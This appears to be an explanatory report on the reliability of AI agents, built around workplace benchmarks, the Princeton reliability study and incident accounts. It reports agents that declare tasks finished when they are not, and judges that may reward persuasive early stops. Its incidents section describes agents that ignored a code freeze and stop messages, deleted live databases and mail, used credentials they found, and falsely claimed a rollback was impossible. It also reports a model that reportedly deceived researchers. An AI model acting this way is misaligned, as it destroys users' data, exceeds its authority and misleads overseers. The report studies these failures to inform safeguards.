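Extra computing raised completion rates more than it raised partial scores. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score on OSWorld 2.0, but Opus wrote about four times as much text per task and completed 18.2% of tasks, while GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. Partial scores alone would not show this difference in completion, which matters most to someone who wants to delegate a whole job.

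### Payments that have to follow the rules

SaaS-Bench and OSWorld 2.0 mostly grade the state of the records after the agent finishes. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) also grades how the agent reached that state. Its 50 tasks, published in October, follow the procedures of a large payments company. The agent has 789 documents, some out of date, and can discover and call 601 business tools. It also talks to a simulated customer, who gives information when asked and approves particular transactions.

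A run achieves strict success only if it meets three conditions:

- **Goal:** the customer gets the requested result.
- **Process:** the agent meets every requirement along the way, such as getting approval before a payment or keeping a minimum balance.
- **Protection:** the agent leaves protected records and funds alone and causes no prohibited side effects.

Ordinary code checks these conditions against the full history of the run. The agent may take any valid route, and the researchers confirmed that each task has at least one.

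In one task, a customer must pay an accountant $60 immediately and another $40 within two minutes, while keeping at least $20 in the account throughout. The account starts with $60. One agent paid the $60 at once, which reduced the balance to zero. After a refund of $18.66 and a correction of $50 arrived, the agent made the second payment, leaving $28.66. The accountant received the full amount on time and the final balance was above the minimum, but the run failed because the balance had fallen below $20 after the first payment.

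A grader that checked only the end result would have passed that run, even though in a regulated business a later refund doesn't cancel the breach. The customer might never notice either, unless the bank charged a fee or another payment bounced while the account was empty.

Claude Opus 5 achieved strict success on 64.0% of tasks and GPT-6 Sol on 61.3%. The difference means little because Opus 5 attempted each of the 50 tasks only once. GPT-6 Sol attempted each task three times and succeeded all three times on 40.0% of them. That share would have been about 23% if every task had been equally hard, so the model's failures were concentrated in certain tasks, as GPT-6 Astra's were in ShellBench.

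Invalid routes account for few of the leading models' failures. Every Opus 5 run that reached its goal also met the other two conditions. GPT-6 Sol reached the goal in 97 of 150 runs and lost five of those for breaking a rule. Qwen3.8-27B broke rules more often, losing 14 of the 63 runs in which it reached the goal. In eight of those 14, it tried to act before approval and the tool refused. A refused attempt moves no money and is less serious than an empty account, but both count as process failures.

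The goal was hard to reach partly because of timing. In one task, the agent has to deliver an item by minute 2. The fast delivery service accepts bookings only until minute 0, but the warehouse does not confirm its stock until minute 1. Waiting for the confirmation would normally be the careful choice, but an agent that waits here will miss the deadline.

The agent also had to find out things the customer knew. When Zhao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the relevant company documents in advance, its strict success rose from 43.3% to 50.0%. When they instead put everything the customer knew into the opening request, it rose to 70.0%. For this model, learning and remembering what the customer wanted was a bigger obstacle than finding the company's rules. Users can apply this result by giving an agent their deadlines, limits and preferences at the start.

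### Why the totals differ so much

| | SaaS-Bench | OSWorld 2.0 | BizAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Best completion at publication | 3.8% | 20.6% | 64.0% |
| How the agent acts | Web browser only | Desktop, through the screen or code | Direct tool calls |
| Length | Usually over 100 steps | Median 1.6 hours for a person | 112 tool calls in an average reference solution |
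| A pass requires | Every check on the results | Every check on the results | Goal, process and protection |

The rise in the third row over six months reflects both newer models and differences between the benchmarks. On OSWorld 2.0, completion went from 20.6% with Claude Opus 4.8 to between 31% and 44% with Opus 5. But results also vary by benchmark for the same model. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 3.8% of SaaS-Bench and 18.2% of OSWorld 2.0, although its partial scores were only five points apart. Opus 5 scored 64.0% on BizAgentBench, well above either of its results on OSWorld 2.0.

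Whether an agent uses direct tool calls or works through a screen probably matters a great deal. A direct tool call normally returns a clear result. One BizAgentBench agent, for example, tried to make a payment too early and received a message that the customer's approval was missing. On a screen, the agent has to find the right field, operate it and work out from the next screenshot what happened. The accounting form gave no warning when it changed Arcturus Digital to Elena Vasquez. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) observed in *OSWorld-MCP* that earlier tests of such agents had mostly measured their skill with screens and largely overlooked direct tool calls.

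None of the three benchmarks gives agents the same tasks through both kinds of access, so we can't tell from their scores how large the effect is. OSWorld 2.0 includes a smaller comparison. Letting Claude Opus 4.7 perform several actions between screenshots raised its completion rate from 13.9% to 18.2%, and Opus 4.8 gained about two percentage points. These gains suggest that the mechanics of using a screen cause some failures, but that removing some of those mechanics still leaves most tasks unfinished. Bypassing the screen has its own risks, such as when GPT-5.5 overwrote the protected spreadsheet row.

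Task length is hard to compare, because one tool call can do what takes a dozen clicks. The 112 calls in a BizAgentBench solution may represent more business operations than 200 steps in a browser, and nobody has timed people on BizAgentBench tasks. Grading also differs. BizAgentBench adds rules about how an agent completes a task, which makes it stricter in one respect, but the leading models seldom broke them. OSWorld 2.0 checks many details of finished documents, images and videos, and an agent can fail any of these checks without doing anything improper.

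Current models' scores vary so much between workplace benchmarks that no single percentage describes how much office work agents can do. In Snorkel AI's December 2026 listings, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 47.5% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks, while the best agent on MBABench 2.0, which involves building financial models in spreadsheets, passes 15.8%.

### Announcing completion too early

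In the expense claim, the agent stopped because it had assessed the work as complete. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how often such assessments are wrong. It gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 mostly technical tasks, such as repairing a scientific analysis or reproducing an experiment. The agents worked through text commands, so difficulties with screens did not affect the results. Each run received a score from 0 to 1, with checks every 30 minutes.

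GPT-6 Astra led the October results, scoring at least 0.95 on 37 of the 77 tasks, including 33 perfect scores. Its average was 0.69 across all tasks and, by the calculation used above, about 0.46 on the 44 tasks without a perfect score.

When an agent reported that it had finished, the harness tested the work and sent the agent back to the task if the work failed. GPT-6 Astra typically first reported completion after seven minutes. On tasks it never solved, it reported completion an average of 24 times. Across all the models, 92% of these reports came from runs that never passed.

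That percentage overstates how often the first announcement is wrong, because a failing run can contribute dozens of announcements while a successful run may contribute only one. An agent that is sent back after each failure may also learn to use the announcement as an easy way to test its work. Outside a benchmark, however, the user would usually receive whatever the agent had produced after seven minutes.

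Many agents kept making progress. The average score rose from 0.29 after half an hour to 0.43 at the end, and 42% of all solutions came after the first hour. Only 65 of more than 1,100 runs ended with a noticeably lower score than at an earlier check, mostly in games and puzzles where a later move can spoil a good position. GPT-6 Astra gained less from the extra time. The checks recorded 36 solutions, one fewer than its final total, and 34 of those came in the first hour. Li and colleagues estimate that it spent an average of $101 on each task it solved and $664 on each one it didn't.

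Nine tasks were far from complete, with no model scoring above 0.2. Eight of them involved finding and repairing faults in an existing analysis. A better final check would show the user that this work had failed, but it would not make the missing repairs.

### Which failures are fatal

An agent can make a mistake and still succeed, so a list of the mistakes in failed runs does not show which ones mattered. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) compared failed and successful runs using 310 records of agents diagnosing faults in computer systems. They labelled each record with up to 14 kinds of failure. The February study covers three older models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B.

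Repeating a step looked bad but did little harm. It occurred in more than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs, and it is often sensible, since an engineer may check the same reading several times to see whether a repair has worked. The failures most closely linked to an unsuccessful run were these:

- stopping too early, or not recognising when the task was finished;
- losing the earlier part of the conversation;
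- drifting away from the original problem;
- failing to ask when the request was unclear.

GPT-OSS-120B lost earlier conversation in 24% of its runs, Kimi K2 in 7% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When Kimi K2 hit a minor error in one of its own scripts, it sometimes began repairing the script instead of the system. Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs averaged 2.6 kinds of failure each, compared with 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, so a stronger model's failures should be easier to trace and fix.

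Sebin and colleagues call faulty checking the strongest predictor of failure across all three models, and report that it was 52% more common in Gemini's failed runs than in its successful ones. Later they list it among the failures from which an agent can recover. These claims can both be true, because a careless check only does harm when there is a mistake to catch, as with the bill dated 19 March. The correlation also doesn't show that faulty checking generally causes runs to fail, since a hard problem could cause both.

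Their main advice for a model like Gemini is to use something other than the model to determine when the work is finished. In their setting, the harness could keep a run going until the alarm that started it had cleared. Office work seldom has such an alarm. For the expense claim, the equivalent would be a check that compares the saved bill's date, amount and payee with the request, and whoever wrote the check would have to know in advance that those details mattered.

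## The same task run five times: the Princeton reliability study

A success rate of 60% can describe two very different agents. Suppose one always gets six of a company's ten routine tasks right and always gets the other four wrong. The company can give it those six and do the rest by hand. If the other agent succeeds three times in five at each of the ten tasks, the company can't safely hand over any of them.

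Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, proposed ways to measure what the average hides. For repeated runs they use a score called outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs of one task that succeed, then

outcome consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

An agent that succeeds in four of five runs has a p of 0.8, so it scores 0.6², or 0.36, on that task. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does an agent that fails all five, because (−1)² is also 1.

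| Agent, with five runs of each task | Average success | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved every time | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves six tasks of ten, never the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| Solves every task three times in five | 60% | 100% | 0% | 0.04 |
| Never solves anything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

An agent that fails a task every time scores well because the measure is meant to be separate from ability. A user who knows that an agent always fails at expense claims can stop giving it those tasks. The last row shows why the score means little without the accuracy figure. By the same formula, GPT-6 Astra scores about 0.77 over three attempts at each ShellBench task, and about a third of that score comes from tasks it failed all three times.

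The low end of the scale is also misleading. An agent that succeeded or failed by coin toss would average 0.2 over five runs of each task, not zero, because some tasks would by chance get mostly successes or mostly failures.

### Four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car-making judge their equipment, and found four recurring concerns. They turned these into twelve measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

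| Dimension | What it covers | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs go the same way | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, use of resources |
| Robustness | Whether success survives changes that should not matter | Failing tools, altered data formats, reworded requests |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them |
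| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly | Compliance, severity of harm |

Each robustness measure is the agent's success rate under changed conditions divided by its normal success rate. An agent that drops from 60% to 45% when users word their requests differently scores 0.75.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. An agent that behaves well on 99% of tasks and does catastrophic damage on the other 1% would score 0.99. Averaging makes rare disasters look minor, even one like Replit's coding agent deleting a live database, so Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score. That score is the plain average of the other three dimensions. Outcome consistency makes up a third of one of those dimensions, so it counts for only a ninth of the overall score.

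### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The researchers used two existing tests, GAIA and τ-bench. The GAIA set they chose has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code before giving a short answer. People usually answer more than 90% correctly. In τ-bench, the agent works for a simulated airline. It talks to a customer, looks up bookings and changes them according to the airline's policies, and it passes if the final database matches the correct one. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. The faulty tasks had made agents look overconfident, because an agent that was rightly sure of its work was still marked wrong.

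The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest dated from early 2024, and the newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from April and May 2026. Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off random word choice, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and the load on the provider's servers.

The researchers then varied the requests and the conditions the agent worked in. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five casual rewordings of each request, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, tools timed out or returned errors, or data arrived in a new format, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the records of the runs for broken rules.

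### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed tools and narrow choices make it easier for a model to behave consistently, while a model answering an open question on the web can go wrong in many more ways.

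Across repeated runs of a task, the models tended to take similar kinds of action but in a different order. This makes the work harder to audit, though it matters little to someone who only wants an invoice paid. Costs also varied between runs, particularly on GAIA.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think that larger models have more ways to approach a problem, so their runs vary more. Another possible explanation is that weak models fail the same tasks every time. If an agent improves from no successes in five runs to four, its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.36. The researchers give consistent failure as the likely reason some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions.

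The trend is therefore flat partly because of the scoring. Most models already scored close to the maximum for coping with failing tools and new formats, so those two measures, which make up two-ninths of the overall score, had little room to rise. The more telling result is that agents which can solve a task still often fail it on another run, even with the newest models in the study.

Safety improved more clearly, as recent models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model, which is consistent with the duplicate payments and inflated totals in ShellBench's freight task. GPT-4o identified these violations, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest having people check its judgements as a next step.

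### Broken tools and reworded requests

Most agents coped well when tools failed, but several did much worse when a user phrased the same request differently. *Key Findings*, the study's companion web page, calls this counterintuitive. The drop was small for most leading models on τ-bench and larger on GAIA. A reworded airline request on τ-bench still leads to one of a few valid actions, but a slightly different reading of a research question on GAIA can start a different search, and every later step builds on that search.

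The rewording test changed the request in every run, but agents in the fault test probably saw few errors, so the two results are hard to compare. The researchers injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but in their published outline of the code, the software retries a failed call up to three times before reporting the failure to the agent. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), and the agent would see an error in about 2% of its calls. In a run with ten calls, it would see no errors about 80% of the time. If the experiment followed that outline, it shows that agents tolerate occasional faults, but it doesn't show whether they can cope with a tool that keeps failing.

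Some rewordings also changed the task itself. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A casual version supplied as an example asks for "the population of paris", so the agent no longer has to identify the city. Other rewordings may have dropped a detail and made the task harder. Sensitivity to wording is probably real, since several models lost a good deal of accuracy, but part of the loss could come from GPT-4o changing the tasks when it paraphrased them.

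### Confidence that does not pick out the failures

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. If an agent assigns 70% confidence to each of ten payments and seven are right, it is perfectly calibrated. But someone with time to check only three of the ten would not know which three to choose. The agent also needs discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination by taking every pair of one success and one failure and counting how often the success got the higher confidence.

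Their combined score, based on the standard Brier score, is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The agent that always reports 70% confidence scores 0.79. An agent that reports 95% confidence on its seven correct payments and 30% on its three wrong ones scores 0.97. The gap looks modest, although the first agent's confidence doesn't help a user find the wrong payments.

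Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination did not improve on GAIA, and some of the newest models were worse at it than their predecessors. It improved on τ-bench, but from such a low base that most models' confidence ratings were still no better than chance at picking out correct work. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than chance. All the agents were badly overconfident on τ-bench.

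The agent gave these ratings when asked afterwards, with access to its whole record. Other methods exist, such as training a second model to predict failures, but asking is available to ordinary users of a commercial model.

### Stopping as if the work were done

An agent that can't tell whether it has succeeded will also stop at the wrong time. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (September 2026), Yin, Guan and colleagues measured how often this happens on the web. They copied seven kinds of consumer website and ran 519 tasks twice, once on the normal site and once with an added complication. A page might load slowly, show a decoy record or report that it had saved a change when it had not. Every task remained possible, and the agent could still see the true state of the site if it checked. The grader inspected the site's database and ignored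 what the agent said.

Six agents, built on models from late 2025 and early 2026, had a pass rate 23 percentage points lower on the altered sites. In 75% of the failures that the researchers could classify, the agent declared itself finished while a required change was missing. Depending on the model, 54% to 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished on an altered site had failed.

One task was to return an item to a shop. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted the return, received a fake success message and ended the run at its fifth step. It never opened the order to check whether the order's status had changed. It completed the same task on the normal site.

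Forged messages of this kind caused only about one failure in six, so they do not explain most of the result. The results on the altered sites also do not show how often agents are wrong on ordinary ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 72% of tasks on the normal sites, so at most 28% of its runs there could have ended in a false finish. On the altered sites, 54% of its finished runs did. An agent that declares a run finished is not always claiming success, since it may stop and admit a problem. The researchers searched the agents' final reasoning for words such as "saved" or "submitted" and found them in about three-quarters of these failures, though a word search would also catch "not saved".

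People did better than the agents. On a subset of 140 tasks, the complications lowered their pass rate by 10 points on a first attempt and by 6 when they repeated the task. Mostly, people just needed more clicks and time. Yin and colleagues conclude that allowing the agents more steps would probably not help, because they stop before running out, and that having them reread the page before finishing is more promising.

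Training and testing may encourage agents to stop early. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), a paper on training agents to use computers, describes web tasks that a judge passed based on screenshots, even though the database recorded no change. The basket was still empty, or the booking had not been sent. Developers who use such judgments to reward agents may teach them to stop early and give a persuasive answer.

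### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Besides rewording requests, users leave details out and add them later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming and arithmetic, into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per message. The 15 models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, did an average of 39% worse than when they received the full instructions at once.

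In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. Eight melt each hour, leaving 12, so he needs five hours. When the problem is given in pieces, the melting can come last. A model that answers before then will give three hours, which is correct based on the information so far. When the last piece arrives, the model may keep that answer or revise it incorrectly.

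Laban and colleagues ran each conversation many times and compared the best runs with the worst. The best runs were only a little worse than when the models received a complete instruction, but the gap between best and worst was much larger. The models could still do the tasks, but much less reliably. They tended to guess at missing details, and to offer a full solution too soon and then rely on it.

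A later paper, *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), supports that last point. It repeated the arithmetic test and found that models did worse when their earlier replies stayed in the context. A detail a model invented early on could carry through several turns into the final answer, much as wrong totals led to more wrong totals in the running-sum experiment.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the original experiment shuffled the pieces, so a user might change a quantity before mentioning it, which would confuse anyone. The objection may be overstated, because Laban and colleagues always put the main request first and describe a simulated user that picked whichever piece fitted the conversation.

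Newer models still have this problem, but it is smaller. *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (The Decoder, February 2026) reports a retest by Laban's team in which models from GPT-5 onward lost 33% accuracy, compared with 39% in the earlier test. On Python programming, some lost only 10% to 20%. Training can also help. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) taught a model to keep a short running summary of what the user had said. Its accuracy improved significantly, even on kinds of problem it had not trained on.

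A user can avoid much of the loss by putting everything into one message, ideally in a new conversation. The BizAgentBench results also support this advice, but it helps less when people discover what they want only while working.

### Objections to a separate measure of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate attention even as models improve, because agents remain far from perfect on realistic work. An agent that never failed would also be perfectly consistent, and it could truthfully claim complete confidence every time. But two imperfect agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the two at the start of this section do.

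An agent with an average success rate of a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. The objection is therefore nearly right for an agent that succeeds 99% of the time, but of little use at 60%. It is weaker still for the other dimensions, because an agent could pass every task in a benchmark and still fail when a user words one differently, or break a privacy rule while passing them.

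Variety is sometimes useful. Someone who asks for product name ideas does not want the same list each time, and an agent that tries different routes may get past an obstacle that would stop a rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues respond that users can drop or reweight any measure that doesn't suit their purpose. This is sensible, but it makes the overall score less meaningful, because that score weights repeating the same actions as heavily as reaching the same result. Most people who hand an agent an invoice would care much more about the result.

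The evidence is narrow, as the researchers acknowledge. Each of the 26 τ-bench tasks accounts for almost four percentage points. They used one harness per benchmark and plan to add Claude Code and Codex. They also report that an agent's reliability on one kind of task is a poor predictor of its reliability on another, which is a good reason to distrust any general ranking based on two benchmarks.

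The newest models in the study are also from May 2026, so its trend can't show whether the later GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are more consistent. Repeated runs on ShellBench showed that Astra, at least, still has a gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time.

### Assisting a person and acting alone

How much an agent's unreliability matters depends on whether someone checks its output. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish agents that assist a person from agents that act alone. A programmer reads a suggested change before using it, so a bad suggestion wastes some time. The researchers think this is why coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes. When a customer-service agent issues a refund, nobody checks it before it reaches the customer. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably could therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable acting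 alone. With 1,000 requests a day, it would mishandle about 100, and its confidence ratings might not help anyone find them.

Whoever checks an agent's work has to look at the result itself. Someone had to open the order to find that the shop never registered the return. Reading the agent's final message would not have caught that, or the misdated bill in SaaS-Bench.

Many products already let agents act without a check. Decodo, a company that ranked 45 browsing agents in August 2026, found 35 whose makers documented that they could carry out multi-step tasks. *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 51% of those 35 had no documented step in which the user confirms an irreversible action. Some may have an undocumented one, but a buyer would have no way to know before the agent did something it could not undo.

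## Deleted databases and inboxes: when an instruction is the only safeguard

An agent with access to a live database or a real mailbox can destroy months of work in seconds. In two well-known accidents, the user had told the agent not to act without permission, but no other software enforced that instruction. Most of the evidence of such accidents comes from the people affected, often in social media posts, so it can show how an accident happens but can't be used to estimate how often agents cause one.

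### Replit's agent deletes a live database

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. In July 2025 he was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. After nine days, the app's database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without permission. The freeze existed only as messages to the agent because Replit had no way to enforce one, according to SaaStr's own account. The agent also worked directly on the production database, which held the live data. SaaStr admits it had not realised that the test and live versions of the app shared a database.

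When some queries returned no data, the agent ran commands that deleted the live records. It then falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore them because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) quotes his 19 July post saying that Replit's rollback feature had worked after all. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback covered database changes, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

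Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and wrote that this "should never be possible". The details of the freeze come from Lemkin's account, and reports disagree about what his eleven warnings concerned. SaaStr says he gave them in capital letters against changing code, while The Register links them to a complaint that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

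The often-repeated claim that the agent "panicked" comes from the agent's own explanation. That explanation is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the records, because a model generates explanations of its actions the same way it generates any other text, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

### OpenClaw loses an instruction

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she connected an agent running in OpenClaw, one of the harnesses in the ShellBench comparison, to her main inbox. She asked it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don’t action until I tell you to". According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent had followed this instruction for weeks on a small test inbox, but it began deleting messages from her main one.

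In an explanation reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness summarises older context, and that her instruction was missing afterwards. If the summary said only that the user wanted old email cleared out, the model would have had a goal but no instruction to wait. Weeks of success on the test inbox had not revealed this risk, presumably because that inbox was too small to need compaction.

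Yue's screenshots show her writing "Do not do that" at 6.01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6.02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6.03, while the agent kept issuing commands. Compaction does not explain this, because an earlier summary could not have removed new messages. The harness may have held the messages back until the current run ended, or the model may have received them and continued. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

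This account rests entirely on Yue's posts and screenshots. CoClaw, a community site about OpenClaw, notes that no public evidence independently confirms that compaction was the cause. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue also says that she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but may have missed one. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it attempted to delete emails. It is unclear whether she got them back.

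### A command that looked harmless

In a third accident, on 28 July 2026, the model was newer and the user had not forbidden anything. A developer was using Claude Opus 5 to rework the comparison pages of a personal website. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) summarises the developer's Reddit post. The agent had a direct connection to the live database and permission to run commands and repair the database's structure without asking.

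The agent used Prisma, a tool for changing the structure of databases. To plan a change, older versions of Prisma replay all previous changes in a second, disposable database, called a shadow database. Prisma empties this database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation, according to *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post from the company on avoiding such accidents. The agent ran a command called "migrate diff" and gave the live database's address as the shadow database.

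Prisma erased all 22 tables and started rebuilding them from an outdated list of changes. Two tables were missing from that list, so Prisma did not recreate them. The site lost its users, its reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The agent then stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database, a far more useful report than the one Lemkin received. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources and had to rebuild the rest.

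This account also comes mainly from one person, although Madden confirms that Prisma could erase a database in this way. Stricter obedience would not have prevented the accident, because the user had allowed the agent to run such commands. An approval prompt might not have helped either, because "diff" suggests a comparison and the address that made the command dangerous came later in the line.

| | Replit, July 2025 | OpenClaw, February 2026 | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 |
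|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Build an app, but change nothing during the freeze | Suggest emails to archive or delete, then wait | Rework web pages and repair the database |
| Access | Live database | Mailbox, including deletion | Live database, code and commands |
| Damaging step | Destructive commands after empty query results | Bulk deletion, reportedly after compaction | Live database named as the disposable one |
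| What could have stopped it | A separate test database | Read-only access to the mailbox | A separate test database or a read-only login |
| Did the data come back? | Yes | Unclear | Mostly |

### How a permission differs from an instruction

A model chooses its next action based on everything in its context. An instruction not to delete anything makes deletion less likely, but an empty query result or an error message also affects what the model does. Permissions are enforced outside the model, so if an agent with a read-only login tries to delete a table, the database rejects the command regardless of what the context contains.

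Small chances of breaking an instruction add up over many actions, just as errors per step do. If an agent obeys 99.9% of the time when disobeying would help it finish the task, it has a 63% chance of disobeying at least once in 1,000 such situations, assuming they are independent. Repeating the instruction in capital letters may raise the 99.9%, but the model can still disobey.

Warnings in software have the same weakness. Madden points out that when a database tool blocks a dangerous command, its error message often includes the option that overrides the block. An agent trying to make the command succeed can add that option. In one case Madden cites, an agent asked to change a single field deleted 87 tables.

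Madden therefore calls these accidents failures of tools, not agents. He has an interest in that conclusion, because his post promotes a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database and no database reset command. His argument is convincing for the July 2026 accident, in which Prisma erased a live database without a confirmation prompt. It fits Yue's accident less well, since a mail program has to be able to delete mail.

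Better training could make models follow instructions more reliably, but even leading developers still struggle with this. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarizes the Wall Street Journal's reporting, says that in internal tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. People had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. A model can evidently get better at working alone without reliably staying within its task.

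### Why agents have more access than they need

Under the long-standing security principle of least privilege, a program should get only the access its current task needs. Agents often get more than that by default. An agent on a personal computer usually runs under its user's login and can open whatever the user can. Programmers also keep passwords in configuration files so their tools can connect automatically, and an agent working in the same folder can use those passwords too.

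Wisp's first-hand account, *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, describes an agent that erased a live database without looking for its password. The agent ran a Prisma command, which a configuration file directed to the live database. With a different file, the same command would have acted on a local database and done no damage. Wisp's automatic release system could run only two safe database commands, but the agent worked in a separate session without that limit.

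Even a careful user may not find a permission narrow enough for the task. Permissions commonly separate reading data from changing it, or ordinary users from administrators, but a task may require only one kind of change to one record. Such broad permissions cause less trouble with human employees, because someone who needs to add a web address is unlikely to try deleting the company's database, even if the same password allows it.

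An accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, shows what can happen when an agent has such a password. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports the founder's account. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. Demystify's *Cursor + Claude Just Nuked a Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the agent's credentials did not match during a routine task, and that it deleted a storage volume to fix the problem. It used an access token (a kind of password for programs) that it had found in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token only to add web domains, but the hosting company, Railway, also accepted it for deletion.

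### When an agent has too little access

The PocketOS agent used the token after its existing access failed. Restricting one login therefore offers little protection if the agent can find a password that grants more access. The user has to restrict everything the agent can reach, including old passwords in files unrelated to the task.

An agent with restricted permissions has to stop when a step requires access it doesn't have, which leaves work for the user. According to Replit's current documentation, its agent can't modify a production database. If a customer's name is misspelt, the agent can find the record in a read-only copy, but the user has to correct it by hand. That is a small amount of work in return for protecting all the other records, though someone with hundreds of corrections to make might be tempted to give the agent a password that lets it change the database.

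How software refuses an action also affects what the agent does next. When the BizAgentBench agent tried to pay too early, the refusal showed what it still needed. An unexplained "access denied" would have given it more reason to try another way to pay.

### Making mistakes reversible

After Lemkin's accident, Replit separated test databases from live ones. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit now flags changes that could remove data, offers a temporary copy of the live system to test them on, and applies them only after the user approves. These rules would probably have prevented the deletion, but they apply to databases that Replit manages. They presumably do not protect an outside database that a user connects by storing its password in the app's settings.

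Replit also promised a planning mode, in which the user can discuss changes without the agent making any. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. The user can stay in planning mode, but once the agent returns to building, it can change the code again.

A test copy protects the original only if the two are fully separate. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes an unverified case from September 2026 in which a developer told Claude Code to modify only a copy of a project. The copy contained a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another, and the agent reached the original files through it. It reportedly deleted about 48,000 of them in 103 seconds, along with the local record of earlier versions.

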